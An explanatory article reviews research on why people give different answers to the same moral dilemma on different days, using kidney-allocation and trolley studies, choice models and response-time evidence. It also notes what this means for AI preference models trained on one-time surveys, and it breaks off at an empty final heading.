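# Whether inconsistent answers to repeated moral dilemmas show irrationality or complex reasoning

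## What does it mean to answer the same moral dilemma differently?

Instability in moral judgment is a person's tendency to answer the same moral question differently at different times, even though nothing relevant has changed. In the most direct studies of it, people decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney.

Suppose that on Monday a woman reads about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. She gives the kidney to A. On Thursday she rereads the same facts, having learned nothing new about either patient, and gives it to B. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that used this pair, with the patients' weight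 and expected working hours added. Participants saw it twice per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and 53% of all the answers went to A.

The woman's change of answer is a *reversal*, a switch of sides between two presentations of the same dilemma. Reversals are not rare. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger kidney study, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that people changed their answers to repeated cases around 6% to 20% of the time. The meaning of a reversal depends partly on what kind of question the woman was answering.

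### Dilemmas and pairwise comparisons

Philosophers define a *moral dilemma* strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces one when morality requires her to do each of two actions, she can do either, she cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The choice of whether to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has lost his mind fails the last condition, since preventing harm plainly matters more than returning property. In the hardest cases, the same principle supports both actions. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses.

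Some philosophers deny that dilemmas in this strict sense exist. They say that Sophie's real duty is to save one child or the other, just as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people has a duty to save one of them. If that is right, a rescuer who met the same situation twice could save the person on the left the first time and the person on the right the second without doing wrong. The kidney case is only partly similar, because the duty to save life applies to both patients but they differ in ways the woman can weigh.

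Psychologists usually use "moral dilemma" more loosely, to mean a choice in which serving one moral value compromises another. Kidney cases are dilemmas in that sense, whether or not both answers would be wrong.

Much of the research on moral judgment has used *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone must sacrifice one thing of value, typically a life, to prevent the loss of another. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe two standard versions. In the switch dilemma, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Gawronski and Ng also point out that in these cases saving more people always means acting, while obeying the rule against killing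 always means doing nothing, so researchers can't use the answers to distinguish a person who merely dislikes intervening from one who holds firmly to the rule.

A *pairwise comparison* is a question that asks which of two options, such as two patients, a person would pick. It avoids the problem with the trolley cases because neither option is to leave things as they are. Boerstler and colleagues note that, for the same reason, findings about trolley cases may not carry over to kidney cases. Researchers can also vary the patients' features freely over many pairs to estimate how much each one matters to a particular person. The patients in the study by Keswani and colleagues had eight features, including years of life gained, child dependents, past drinking, violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

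### Judgment, choice and preference

An answer to a pairwise comparison may express a judgment about who ought to get the kidney, a choice, or a preference. These usually agree, but they can differ.

A moral judgment is a claim about what is right, so two judgments can contradict each other. If only one patient can have a kidney, a woman who says on Monday that A should get it and on Thursday that B should get it instead was wrong at least once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, contrast moral judgments with tastes. Nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and denies it the next, with no reason for the change, can expect to be called inconsistent.

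Two different choices do not contradict each other in the way that two claims do. People also distinguish between what they would do and what is right. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students a set of dilemmas, most of them moral, and asked whether each act was acceptable and whether they would do it. In the moral dilemmas, the students accepted the sacrifice 43% of the time but said they would carry it out 51% of the time. But when the victim was a close relative such as a parent or a child, more students found the sacrifice acceptable (38%) than were willing to make it (30%). A student who answers no to one of these questions and yes to the other has not reversed their answer, because the questions differ.

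Even a question about judgment can be ambiguous. Many studies ask participants whether an act is "appropriate", and *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* objects that this word doesn't distinguish permissible acts from required ones. This matters for reversals because, if the woman thinks either patient may have the kidney, she can pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing her judgment.

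The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's own comparative evaluation, in which she ranks one thing above another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. On that definition, it makes little sense to ask whether Thursday's choice was a slip, because there is no separate preference for it to misrepresent. Economists have largely not followed him. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) separates several everyday meanings of the word, including what a person enjoys more, what she judges to be better and what she would pick. He argues that economists should use it to mean a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant. He adds that making such a ranking is demanding and leaves more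 room for mistakes than comparing enjoyments does. This meaning best fits a decision about a kidney, where enjoyment is irrelevant.

The kidney studies do not fully separate judgments, choices and preferences. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants who *should* receive the kidney. In their second study, a pop-up window then read "You are about to give the kidney to Patient A" (or B), which makes the answer something like a choice. They describe what they measured as moral preferences.

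Strict preference is asymmetric by definition, meaning that a person who prefers A to B does not at the same time prefer B to A. So the woman's two answers cannot both express one strict preference that she held all week. Her preference may have changed, or one of the answers may have failed to express it. She may also have had no strict preference between these patients, either because she was indifferent or because she had never ranked them.

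### Reversals, framing effects and cycles

How researchers count reversals depends on the form of the answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it" and counted a reversal only when a rating crossed the midpoint, so a change from 1 to 3 did not count. A pairwise comparison has no midpoint, so every changed answer is a reversal.

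Researchers also change a dilemma's surface details when they repeat it, to make it harder for participants to recognize. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients between left and right and reordered their features, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names. "The same dilemma" therefore means one with the same morally relevant facts.

In a *framing effect*, by contrast, people's answers change with the wording or order of the dilemmas while the facts stay fixed. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that describing the options in terms of killing or saving strongly influenced how people resolved dilemmas, while the order of the dilemmas mattered in some sets and had no major effect in others. A person could be highly susceptible to framing and still give the same answer every week if the wording stayed the same. The boundary is a little blurred, since a patient's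 position on the screen is itself a detail of presentation. Giving each wording to a different group does not show how many individuals would change their answers on seeing both, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people under different framings.

A *cycle* needs at least three options. Suppose the woman picks A over B because A has a dependent, B over a third patient C because B would gain more years, and C over A because C has waited longest. She could repeat those three answers every week without reversing any of them. Someone who has compared only two patients can reverse an answer but cannot produce a cycle. An argument that cycles are irrational therefore does not settle whether reversals are.

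### The Bradley–Terry model

A fixed ranking predicts the same answer every time. To describe people who vary, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option has a score, *s*, and the difference between the scores fixes the odds of picking one option over the other:

ln [ P(A) / P(B) ] = *s*(A) − *s*(B)

The left-hand side is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the equation can be rearranged to give the probability of picking A:

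P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

If the scores are equal, the difference is 0, the odds are 1 to 1, and the person picks A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, the odds are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, and the person picks A about 73% of the time (2.72 / 3.72). If the person's answers on two occasions are independent, the chance that they differ is 2 × P(A) × P(B), shown in the last column below.

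| Score difference | Chance of picking A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

So the model predicts a good many reversals even from someone who leans clearly toward one patient.

In the kidney studies, each patient's score is a weighted sum of the patient's features, and every participant has her own weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained, 0.6 to each dependent and 0.2 to each year of waiting, and ignores everything else. Patient A's score is then 1.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.6, and Patient B's is 2.0 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.6. This is a *close call*, a dilemma in which the two options score almost equally on a person's own priorities, and the model predicts that she will pick each patient half the time. If A stood to gain 20 years instead of 10, A's score would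 rise to 3.6 and she would pick A about 73% of the time. Researchers work backward from a participant's answers, looking for the weights that best fit them.

The model has limits that matter for interpreting reversals. It cannot represent a cycle of preferences, because if A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. Boerstler and colleagues list the absence of cycles among its assumptions. The model also cannot separate strength of conviction from consistency. Doubling all of the woman's weights would leave her ranking of every pair unchanged but would raise a 73% chance of choosing one patient to 88%, so large weights may reflect strong priorities or just careful, consistent answering. Most importantly, the model gives the probability of an answer but not its cause. A 50% probability could mean that the woman agonizes over the two patients, tosses a coin or isn't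 paying attention.

### Five candidate explanations

Five explanations of the woman's reversal are possible. She may have made a mistake, because her attention lapsed or she compared the patients imprecisely, so one of her answers did not reflect what she values. Her preference may have been unformed, so she put together a ranking each time from whatever came to mind. She may have weighed many features carefully on both days and reached different answers because the choice was close. She may have deliberately randomized who got the kidney, to hedge or to be fair to both patients. Or she may have changed her mind for good between Monday and Thursday, and would now pick B every time.

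These explanations can overlap. A woman with no settled ranking may also be tired, and one who deliberates at length may change her mind permanently.

Which explanation is correct matters to developers of AI systems, some of whom want their systems to follow people's moral views on organ allocation or the behavior of self-driving cars. These developers ask people to choose between pairs of options, then use the answers to train a *preference model*, a statistical model that predicts which option a person would choose. According to Boerstler and colleagues, developers almost always survey people only once, and Keswani and colleagues also describe this as the standard approach. If each question also appears only once, the data cannot show a reversal. A developer who surveyed the woman on Monday would record that she favors A, and one who surveyed her on Thursday would record that she favors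 B. Asking her on both days would reveal the conflict but not how to resolve it. If Monday's answer was a slip, the system should disregard it, but if she meant to give both patients a chance, following either answer alone would misrepresent her view.

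## How often do people change their answers?

Almost everyone gives the same answer every time when a case about who should get a kidney has an obvious answer. When a case divides people, a person's answers a few days apart conflict roughly 15% to 30% of the time. For trolley-style dilemmas, the rate is 8% to 20%. Published figures vary more than these ranges suggest because researchers count different things.

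### Sacrificial dilemmas

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017) reports what seems to be the first direct test. The researchers asked 122 adults whether the sacrifice in each of five dilemmas was appropriate, yes or no, and asked them again at least eight days later. Participants' average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66. A correlation of 0 would mean that the first average didn't help predict the second, and 1 would mean that it predicted it perfectly. The researchers took their result as a sign of high consistency.

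A correlation does not show how many people changed their answers, though. If every participant had become more willing to sacrifice by the same amount, the correlation would have been 1, even if many of them had switched from rejecting the sacrifice to accepting it. Averaging over five dilemmas also hides changes that cancel out. Someone who accepts pulling the lever but rejects pushing the man one week, and does the opposite the next, has the same average both times.

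In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first study, 288 people rated six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart, on the seven-point scale. They changed 49% of their ratings. About half of these changes, or 24% of all ratings, affected only the strength of a judgment and stayed on the same side of the midpoint. Another 11% or so of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, labeled "Neither". The remaining 14% were reversals, which crossed the midpoint. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the six-point distance between the ends of the scale.

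The rate of changed answers was lowest, at 8%, in a dilemma where a surgeon could kill a healthy patient during a routine operation and use the organs to save five others. It was highest, at 20%, in a dilemma where a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one.

Reversals were also spread widely among the participants. About 46% never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma, 16% on two and about 5% on more. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma, about 41% would have had no reversals across all six, which is close to the actual 46%. So a few erratic people cannot account for the result. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that reversals matter for psychologists who use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, because about one participant in seven would be classified differently a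 week later.

The correlations in this study also averaged 0.66, but the figure is not directly comparable with that of Helzer and colleagues. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of single dilemmas and averaged the results, whereas Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five dilemmas. The second method would normally give a higher figure because averaging partly cancels random fluctuations.

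### Kidney cases

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies, with final samples of 19 and 52 people. Each session contained 60 kidney cases. Six of these appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and people to disagree on the other three.

They measured *response stability*, the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match their most frequent one. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. With two options, the minimum is 50%, because the more frequent answer must make up at least half.

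In Study Two, stability averaged 99% or more on each of the easy cases. In one easy case, both patients would gain 10 years of life and neither had dependents, but patient B had waited seven years and patient A only one, and the remaining differences also favored B. On the three contested cases, stability averaged between 86% and 88%. Individual participants' stability on those cases ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six cases.

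Stability was higher in Study One, partly because two of its three "contested" cases did not divide participants much. On the third, which did divide them, stability was 90%.

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with far more people. They analyzed 404 participants who completed at least three of five sessions, held about 45 hours apart. Six cases appeared twice in every session, and the researchers graded them by how much the patients' eight features conflicted. In the two simplest cases, one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other. In two more cases, two features favored each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favored each patient.

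Participants were clearly steadier on the two simplest cases than on the other four. Their overall range of 6% to 20% is the average share of answers that departed from a person's usual choice, from the steadiest of the six cases to the least steady. (The paper's prose at one point defines response stability as this share of departures, but its formula uses the share of matching answers, which is the only reading that fits the stated range of 50% to 100%.)

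Even 6% is well above the 1% or less that Boerstler and colleagues found on their easy cases. The choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. In two of Boerstler and colleagues' three easy cases, nothing favored the less popular patient, whereas that patient had some advantage in all of Keswani and colleagues' simplest cases. In one of these, for example, the patient who was worse off on seven features would gain 15 years of life from the transplant, while the other would gain only 10.

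### From stability to reversals

A person with a stability of 86% departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. If their answers are independent, as in the Bradley–Terry model, they reverse themselves more often than that, because a reversal is a difference between any two particular answers. The chance of a reversal is twice the product of the chances of each answer, or 2 × *s* × (1 − *s*) for a person with stability *s*, which is 24% when *s* is 0.86.

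That calculation works for one person. For a group, the average stability leaves the reversal rate partly open. If all the members have a stability of 86%, they reverse 24% of the time. But a group in which 72% of people never waver and 28% toss a coin also has an average stability of 86%, and its members reverse only 14% of the time on average (half the time for the coin-tossers and never for the rest). The true figure must lie between these extremes, and it depends on how much people differ. If *m* is the average stability and σ its standard deviation across people, the average reversal rate is

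2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2σ²

Boerstler and colleagues reported standard deviations of about 14 percentage points for their contested cases. Putting these into the formula gives reversal rates of roughly 17% to 20%. By the same reasoning, the 6% that Keswani and colleagues reported for the steadiest case becomes a range of 6% to 11%, and the 20% for the least steady case becomes a range of 20% to 32%.

These rates are somewhat higher than the 14% for sacrificial dilemmas, but that doesn't show that kidney cases are harder. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong let people answer "Neither" to the sacrificial dilemmas, whereas participants in the kidney studies who can't decide have to pick a patient anyway, and may pick a different one next time.

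Response stability has two other quirks. It is inflated when a case appears only a few times, because even someone who tosses a coin for every answer will usually give one answer more than half the time. With six presentations, the number in three of Keswani and colleagues' sessions, her stability would average about 66%. With 20, the maximum in Boerstler and colleagues' Study Two, it would average about 59%. The measure also ignores the order of the answers. A woman who chose A throughout the first week and B throughout the second would have a stability of 50%, the same as someone who alternated between the patients every day, although only the first seems to have changed her mind.

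### Agreement between fitted models

The repeated cases made up a small part of each session. To use the other answers as well, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers from each session. They then used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two, and checked how often two models picked the same patient. If a participant decided the same way on Monday and Thursday, the models from those days should largely agree.

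On average, random forest models (which combine many decision trees) from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs. Simpler linear models agreed a little more often. Random forest models of two different people agreed on about 74%.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret alone, because a model trained on only 60 answers will be wrong about some of the millions of pairs outside its training data. Boerstler and colleagues therefore generated perfectly consistent answers from a fixed rule. In Study Two, the rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and then used the remaining features in a set order. Models fitted to different sessions of these artificial answers agreed about 88% of the time. So even with perfect consistency, the models would have disagreed about 12% of the time, and models fitted to real participants'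 answers agreed about 8 percentage points less often than the artificial ones.

Those 8 points may overstate how much people's priorities changed. With randomly generated patients, waiting time alone determines the answer in about three-quarters of cases under the artificial rule. A model can probably learn such a rule from 60 answers more easily than it can learn the priorities of someone who weighs five features. Even a perfectly consistent person who weighs five features might therefore have scored below 88%.

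Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than they agreed with others. The real gap is probably wider, because the two figures come from models trained on different amounts of data. To compare different people, they trained each model on all of a person's sessions, which gave several hundred answers. To compare one person's sessions, they trained each model on a single session of 60 answers. More data means fewer prediction errors, which inflates the agreement between different people relative to people's agreement with themselves.

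Keswani and colleagues adjusted for another problem, which is that two unrelated models will often agree by luck. Their measure, *model stability*, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

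### Minutes, days and years

If people gradually and permanently change their minds, reversals should become more common as the time between two answers grows. The evidence covers gaps from a few minutes to two and a half years, although no single study spans the whole range.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured changes over a short interval. Its 2,159 participants judged everyday conflicts from an internet forum, such as whether a man was wrong to hide his wealth from his partner. Each participant gave a verdict and a confidence rating on two conflicts, then answered again in the same session. The control group did only a short sorting task in between. They changed their verdict or kept it with less confidence in 5.3% of cases, so outright reversals were rarer still. This rate is close to the minimum, since people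 can easily remember what they said a few minutes ago.

In another group of the experiment, participants learned how many forum users disagreed with them but saw no arguments, and 15.9% changed their answers rather than 5.3%. Someone who mentions a dilemma to friends between two sessions of a study could be influenced in the same way, even though the facts of the case haven't changed.

Over days, Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (a rank correlation of −0.12).

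The data for longer periods come from questionnaires. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared the six sacrificial dilemmas with two surveys in which people rate general moral statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes items such as "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal", and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers topics such as family, fairness and property. The table gives the range of correlations across the dilemmas or across each survey's moral topics.

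| What people answered | People | Time between answers | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire | 137 | 30 days | 0.66–0.87 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 137 | 30 days | 0.46–0.75 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 123 | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 127 | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 |
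| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 |

Rehren also had the individual answers behind the last two rows, so he could count reversals. Depending on the topic, people reversed 13% to 20% of their judgments over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the year that followed. He concludes that judgments about sacrificial dilemmas are not unusually unstable, even though philosophers designed those dilemmas to be difficult.

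The different time gaps make that conclusion less certain. There were as many reversals on the dilemmas after a week as on the general statements after two and a half years. Answers to dilemmas may really be less stable, in which case more of them would change after a longer wait. Or most of the variation in both kinds of judgment may appear within days and then stop growing, as one would expect if answers fluctuate around a fairly fixed view. Deciding between these explanations would require a study that asked the same people the same questions at both short and long intervals.

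The lower reversal rate over one year doesn't show that shorter gaps produce fewer reversals either, because people may become steadier with practice. On the dilemmas, reversals also fell slightly between the second and third rounds, from 14% to 12%, even though the gaps were equal.

### Doctors and other professionals

Doctors who make such decisions for a living might be more consistent than laypeople. Boerstler et al. and Keswani et al. both recruited from the general public, and both say that medical professionals could give different results.

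The closest evidence on doctors comes from *Stability of Attitudes Regarding Physician-Assisted Suicide*, which reports on interviews in which doctors, patients and members of the public judged the same short end-of-life cases on two occasions. Between 69% and 95% of people gave stable answers, depending on the case. Doctors were not consistently more stable than the others. On assisted suicide for a patient in pain, 69% of doctors gave stable answers, compared with 81% in the other groups. On euthanasia, where the doctor rather than the patient performs the final act, doctors were more stable than the others in every case except the one about pain. Doctors were also significantly more likely to move toward opposing both practices over time. Inattention alone would not obviously push answers in one direction, so some of these doctors may have changed their views.

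Professional judgments can vary even when they are not moral ones. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* describes a survey in which 59 medical students and 43 junior doctors sorted emergency patients by urgency on a standard scale. Their repeated ratings of a patient matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. The scale has more than two levels, so the 74% is not comparable with a stability of 74% in a kidney study. Still, the result suggests that training and written criteria don't eliminate inconsistency.

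### Who and what the kidney studies left out

All the kidney cases were hypothetical. Responsibility for a real patient's treatment might make people more careful and therefore more consistent, or it might make them agonize and change their answers more often.

Dropout was heavy. Of the 1,410 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study, 404 (29%) provided the data for the main results, and only 132 completed all five sessions. Boerstler and colleagues kept 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. Both teams also removed sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, such as a case where one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. People who keep returning and pass these checks are probably more conscientious than average, so the published rates probably understate how often the general public would change its answers. Returning participants also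 had more chances to recognize a repeated case and copy their earlier answer, which would lower the rates further.

The rates also depend on which cases the researchers repeated. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately mixed very easy cases with contested ones. Keswani and colleagues tested 17 cases on 67 people and kept six that ranged widely in how much people agreed about them. Neither set is a random sample of the choices hospitals face when allocating kidneys. An average over all six cases would mostly reflect the mix of cases, so the rate for each kind of case is more informative.

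## Are the changed answers mistakes?

Some reversals could be errors. The woman choosing between the two kidney patients may have had the same values all week but failed to apply them on one of the two days, Monday or Thursday. She may have been careless and skimmed the facts, misread a number or clicked the wrong button. Or she may have read everything and done her best but compared the patients imprecisely, as someone who lifts two parcels of nearly equal weight may not pick the same one as heavier each time.

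Both kinds of error are *response noise*, variation in answers that does not come from a change in what the person values. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, express it as a formula. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the patients' scores, the person picks A whenever

*u*(A) − *u*(B) + ε > 0

where ε is a random error, drawn afresh for each answer from a bell curve centered on zero. They contrast this with *preference noise*, in which the weights behind the scores vary from one answer to the next. With response noise, the woman gives a dependent the same importance every day but sometimes misjudges the total. With preference noise, a dependent matters more to her on Monday than on Thursday, and neither answer has to be a slip.

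### The drift diffusion model

The formula gives the probability of each answer but not how long it takes. Response times can help distinguish careless answers, which should be fast, from imprecise ones, which need not be. The *drift diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, predicts both probabilities and response times. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), it is the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience.

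In this model, a person choosing between patients *p* and *q* gathers evidence in small steps:

X(t) = X(t−1) + α(*u*(*p*) − *u*(*q*)) + noise

X(t) is the running total after step *t*, starting at zero. Each step adds a fixed amount, the *drift*, which is proportional to the gap between the patients' scores. The constant α reflects how efficiently the person turns that gap into evidence. Each step also adds a random amount that is as likely to favor one patient as the other. The person picks *p* if the total reaches an upper threshold and *q* if it reaches a lower one. The response time is the time these steps take plus the time needed to read the case.

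Suppose α is 0.05, the thresholds are +10 and −10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per step. The woman keeps her earlier weights of 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.6 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year of waiting.

In a first, easy case, patient A would gain 20 years, has two dependents and has waited nine years, for a score of 5. Patient B would gain six years, has no dependents and has waited two years, for a score of 1. The gap is 4, so the drift is 0.2 per step toward A. If the first three random amounts are +0.9, −1.3 and +0.4, the total goes to 1.1, then 0, then 0.6. A single step can easily move the total toward B, because the noise is typically several times larger than the drift. But the drift is always toward A, while the noise largely cancels out over many steps. On average the woman decides after about 48 steps, and she picks A 98% of the time.

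In the original pair, the close call, both patients score 2.6, so the drift is zero and only noise moves the total. The total takes about 100 steps on average to reach a threshold, and it is equally likely to reach either one.

For thresholds of ±*b*, a drift of *v* and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the general formulas are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*bv*))

average steps = (*b* / *v*) × tanh(*bv*)

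where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and the average is *b*² when the drift is zero. (The formulas are exact for infinitely small steps and approximate here.) With the numbers above, 2*bv* equals the gap in scores, so the probabilities are those of the Bradley–Terry model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) makes the same point about a standard version of the model: without the response times, it reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry.

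| Gap in scores | Chance of picking A | Chance that two answers differ | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 92 |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 76 |
| 4 | 98% | 4% | 48 |

Close calls should therefore bring both more reversals and slower answers. Studies of other moral choices have found the slower answers. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, analyzed 22,451 judgments by Americans on the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. People took longer on dilemmas where their estimated priorities left the choice uncertain. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) similarly reports that response times for altruistic choices peaked where the fitted model predicted indifference.

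The drift diffusion model can also represent carelessness, as a low threshold. If the woman is in a hurry and settles for half as much evidence (thresholds of ±5), she decides the easy case in about 19 steps instead of 48, and the chance that two answers differ rises from 4% to 21%. Careless reversals should therefore be quick and occur in easy cases as well as hard ones.

### Evidence on carelessness

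Boerstler and colleagues looked for signs of carelessness in their kidney data and found few. If people changed their answers because they skimmed, discarding the fastest answers should have raised response stability, but in Study Two it did not. Unstable answers were also slower than stable ones. For one case, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for stable answers.

The pop-up window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they took back fewer than 2% of their choices. On the contested cases, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual one, so misclicks can explain only a small part of the inconsistency. The pop-up would not have caught every careless answer, though, because someone who is clicking through the survey will click through the pop-up as well.

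The easy cases put a tighter limit on carelessness. Someone who guesses at random will pick the less popular patient half the time, however obvious the case. Since at most 1% of answers to the easy cases in Study Two departed from a person's usual choice, participants can have guessed on at most about 2% of them. Guessing at that rate would account for about one percentage point of the departures on the contested cases. This argument also covers participants who glance at their phones halfway through a case. Response times would miss them because they answer slowly, but phones are no more distracting during hard cases than easy ones. The argument can't exclude the possibility that some participants read a hard case, find it unpleasant and give up.

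Slow unstable answers fit imprecise comparison if people have different priorities, so that a case is close for some and easy for others. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that when the drift and thresholds are fixed, the time a decision takes does not depend on which option wins. If every participant saw the same gap between two patients, their unusual answers would therefore be no slower than their usual ones. But suppose half the participants see a gap of 0 and half a gap of 4. The first group is slower and gives nearly all of the unusual answers, so across both groups unusual answers would take about 98 steps on average and usual ones about 66. That ratio of roughly 1.5 is similar to the one between 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. The gaps are invented, so the close match is a coincidence, but the example shows that the model can produce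 a difference of the observed size without unusual assumptions.

Carelessness may still explain some people's reversals. Keswani and colleagues divided the participants in the larger kidney study by their response stability and model stability. The 153 people who were unstable in both respects answered faster than the 55 whose answers varied but whose models stayed much the same, as one would expect if the 153 weren't trying very hard. The limit on guessing is also looser in that study, at around 12% of answers, because even the steadiest case had 6% departures.

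### Evidence on imprecise comparison

If imprecise comparison causes reversals, people should choose more consistently when the patients' scores are further apart. Boerstler and colleagues estimated these scores from each participant's own choices and found that stability rose with the gap in scores. The correlation was 0.43, so the gap accounts for about 18% of the variation in stability.

The method itself may produce some of that correlation. Random answers show no consistent preference, so the estimated weights come out near zero and every pair of patients looks like a close call. A careless person would seem to face many close calls and would also reverse often, which would produce the correlation without any careful comparison. The contrast between easy and contested cases is better evidence because the same people answered both.

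The number of features on which the patients differed explained little of the variation in stability. Under preference noise, the weights themselves fluctuate, and every feature on which the patients differ adds its own fluctuation to the gap. If two pairs have the same average gap, the pair that differs on more features should therefore be reversed more often. Under response noise, only the final comparison is noisy, so the gap alone should matter. The finding therefore favors stable values, though only mildly, because Boerstler and colleagues had at most five features and six repeated cases per study in which to detect an effect. The number of differences was also a poor guide in the larger study, where the two steadiest cases differed on all eight features and two of the less steady ones differed on only four.

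Keswani and colleagues found the same links to difficulty and time. Each extra point of gap went with about 4 percentage points more stability, and people who took longer over the repeated cases were somewhat less stable. They conclude that instability is not just "random noise", since it is associated with how hard people find a case and how long they deliberate. That doesn't follow if "noise" includes imprecise comparison. In the drift diffusion model, randomness is the only reason people reverse an answer, yet reversals are more common in difficult cases and go with slow answers. The associations do count against noise that affects all cases equally, as misclicks would.

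Slow, unstable answers to closely balanced dilemmas also fit explanations other than the drift diffusion model. The person may have no settled priorities, or may reconsider every feature of the dilemma at length.

### Could the survey be at fault?

Another version of the mistake account puts the error in the measurement. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that people's judgments about sacrificial dilemmas are steady in real life, but that their study, or perhaps any study, failed to capture this. *Measurement error* is the difference between an observed value and the true value. For example, a faulty bathroom scale may show a different weight each morning even if the person's weight hasn't changed.

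Psychologists usually estimate this kind of error by assuming that each rating is a person's true judgment plus an independent random error. The correlation between two rounds of ratings then equals the share of the variation that comes from true differences between people. The average correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas would mean that about a third of the variation is error. Researchers could remove most of it by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. If each person rated the same dilemma five times, their average ratings would have a retest correlation of about 0.91.

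Many researchers accept a correlation of 0.70 or more as adequate, and the margin of error around 0.66 includes 0.70. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong stress that this threshold is only a convention and that some uses of the data require more precision than others. Their third round of questions gives some support to the measurement-error argument, because people who had changed their judgment of a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Random error around a true judgment near the middle of the scale would produce that pattern, but a lasting change of mind would not.

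One weakness of the argument is that it needs a reason why answers would be so much noisier in surveys than in real life. The usual reason is that participants don't take hypothetical cases seriously, but this is the carelessness explanation again, and the kidney data contain little sign of carelessness except in some people. The argument also assumes that people have a true judgment that the survey fails to measure. If a woman's priorities favor two patients equally, she has no preference that a better questionnaire could reveal.

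### Professionals who contradict themselves

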